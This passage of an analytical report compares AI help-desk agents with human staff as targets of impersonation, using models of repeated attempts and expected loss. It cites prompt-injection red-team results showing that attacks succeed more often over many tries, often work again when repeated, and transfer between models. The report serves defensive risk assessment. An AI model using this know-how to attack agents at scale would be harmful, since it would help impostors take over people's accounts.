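However, the check has to work. Meta said that before relaunching Instagram's tool, it would repair the check that compares the email address a person gives with the one on file. The Decoder reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code from the owner's phone, but Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. If Meta is right, a second fixed check protected some accounts after the first one failed.

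Fixed checks also don't work for customers who have lost both their phone and their email account. Someone has to decide whether to make an exception for them, and impostors can also claim to have lost both. A test of a company with strict checks should therefore send many of its forged calls through the exception process.

### How repeated attempts add up

The company-level rates in the first section came from a formula that also applies to a single agent. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

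1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Agents and staff need to be compared over the same number of calls. If an agent grants 2% of forged requests, an impostor's chance of at least one success passes 35% after 22 calls, about the same as the chance from one call to staff who grant 35%. But an impostor who made 22 calls to different workers would almost certainly succeed, so repeated calls don't cancel the agent's advantage.

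| Calls | Agent that grants 2% | Staff who grant 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35% |
| 5 | 10% | 88% |
| 22 | 36% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 87% | Nearly 100% |

Attackers may be able to make far more attempts on an agent than on staff. A caller who spends ten minutes on each conversation needs almost four hours to make 22 calls to staff. If the agent answers text chats, a program could hold 22 conversations at once for very little money. A company should compare staff and agent at equal k to learn which is harder to deceive, then estimate how many attempts each would face.

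Failed attempts also matter because they can raise an alarm. Suppose each refusal has a chance a of triggering an alarm that ends the campaign, and the attacker otherwise keeps calling. Each call then ends the campaign in success with probability p or in an alarm with probability (1 − p)a, so the attacker's overall chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

| Chance that a refusal ends the campaign | Agent that grants 2% | Staff who grant 35% |
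|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 84% |
| 50% | 4% | 52% |
| 100% | 2% | 35% |

Alarms help the agent most, because an attacker needs many tries to get past it and each refusal is another chance to stop them. Without alarms, the agent's low failure rate only delays an attacker who can keep trying freely. IRS employees rarely reported the 2007 test calls, so a company shouldn't assume that its staff will raise an alarm. A log of refused requests works as an alarm only if a person or program acts on it and can recognize the same attacker under a new name.

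### Where the formula goes wrong

Prompt injection tests show how real models respond to repeated attempts, and so whether failures follow the formula, but their rates can't serve as a baseline for phone impersonation. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for two recent models, one of which Anthropic makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for an older model.

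| Model | Success on one try | Tries allowed | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rates are all lower than predicted, probably because failures cluster. A model fails quickly in some situations but resists almost every attack in others. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If those attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios and had all been equally likely to work, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13.

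Clustering makes an agent safer than the formula implies in most situations but much less safe in a few. A company can't rely on the average if an attacker can identify those few.

### One flaw on every copy

Two agents that each grant 2% of forged requests in a test may fail in different ways. One might have a 2% chance of granting any forged request, while the other always grants the same 2% of them and never the rest. Testing many different forged requests once each would not show which kind of agent it is.

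An attacker with 1,000 target accounts and one call for each would take about 20 accounts from the erratic agent. Against the consistent agent, the attacker would need about 50 calls on average to find an attack that works, and could then use it to take the other 950 accounts. The number of copies of the agent answering calls makes no difference, because they all have the same flaw.

Current models appear to be closer to the consistent agent. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. On an erratic agent with a 0.5% failure rate, only about one repeat in 200 would have worked.

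Switching to another company's model may not help much either. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tested older models as web-browsing agents, found a similar pattern. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1.

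The contest may overstate both problems. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, and they could see the agent's whole conversation in advance, which a caller usually can't. They also got only one turn, so the results don't show whether a story that works in one live conversation will work in the next.

Human errors of judgment vary more from person to person. DEF CON contestants who met resistance called back until they reached someone more helpful, without knowing in advance who that would be. But staff make the same errors when they all follow the same weak rule. T-Mobile's call-log check failed in all ten Princeton calls, regardless of which employee answered.

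Defenders also benefit when every copy shares a flaw, because one repair protects them all. Meta disabled its recovery tool the day it identified the attacks, whereas years of training at the IRS did not prevent the 60% result in 2007. The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the flaw. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the start of the Instagram breach 44 days before its discovery, and the breach affected an average of about 460 people a day in that time.

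To find out which kind of agent they have, testers should repeat every successful attack at least ten times and report how often it works again. They should do the same with successful stories on different workers.

### Counting the cost

A success rate leaves out how often impostors call and what each success costs. A simple estimate includes both:

expected annual loss = forged requests per year × share granted × average loss per success

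In this invented deployment, a help desk receives 40 forged requests a year, and each one that succeeds costs the company $5,000. The agent that replaces it may attract more attempts because it is always available, or it may have permission to do more, such as changing the bank account that receives an employee's pay.

| Who answers | Forged requests | Share granted | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
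|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 35% | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Agent, same conditions | 40 | 2% | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Agent, more attempts | 1,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent, wider permissions | 40 | 2% | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Agent, both | 1,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

The staff's rate is 17.5 times the agent's, so the agent loses its advantage once either the number of forged requests or the loss per success grows by more than that factor. Smaller increases in both can have the same effect. For example, five times as many attempts and four times the loss per success would multiply the agent's losses by 20, which would put them above the staff's.

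*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes Rabanser and colleagues' risk score, which multiplies how often an agent breaks its rules by how serious the violations are. The score doesn't include the number of requests, so a company still has to multiply the score by its own number of requests.

Agents with the same expected loss can differ greatly in how bad their worst incident is. An agent that receives 1,000 forged requests a year and fails on 2% of them might let in 20 impostors every year. Another might let in none for nine years, then 200 in a single week after someone finds a flaw. Both average 20 a year over a decade, but many companies could absorb the first pattern and not the second. A fixed limit should therefore cover the worst single incident as well as the annual average. Capping resets per hour limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw.

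### Which standard fits which decision

When an agent replaces staff, the company should compare it with the whole human process, because the change may also remove the colleagues who warn each other and the supervisors who review unusual requests. The test should subject staff and the agent to the same number of attempts and include every control that will exist after the change. The company should then estimate the loss using the volume it expects the agent to receive. Matching the average worker is a reasonable minimum, but it is enough on its own only if the volume, permissions and other controls stay the same.

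A company that adds an agent beside its staff needs to know whether the two together do better than staff alone. If both must approve a request and their errors are independent, an impostor's chance of success is 35% of 2%, or 0.7%, but requiring both approvals also turns away more genuine callers. If staff approve whatever the agent approves, the impostor's chance stays at the agent's 2%. If a caller whom the agent refuses can try again with a worker, it rises to about 36%, slightly above the 35% for staff alone.

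The agent should meet the trained-worker standard, since staff will rely on what it tells them. How much the standard matters depends on the agent's role. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that distinguishes agents that only recommend an action, agents that need approval before acting, agents that act unless someone stops them, and agents that act with no human involvement. A worker who has to approve each reset can catch an error before it does damage, but a worker who can only stop the agent has to notice the error in time.

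**Granting a new permission.** A fixed limit suits this decision best. Staff may never have had the same power, and even if they did, the rate at which attackers fooled them doesn't determine how much loss the company can bear. The agent also needs a new test, because its earlier results may not apply. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since replaced, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 tries.

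Suppose the company in the table will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year from letting the agent change bank details. With 1,000 forged requests and $100,000 at stake in each, the agent could grant no more than one in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this standard would take about 6,000 independent attempts without a success. Reducing the stakes would be easier. If the software held back large payments after a change so that each success cost at most $2,000, the 2% agent would cause an expected loss of $40,000, which is within the $50,000 limit.
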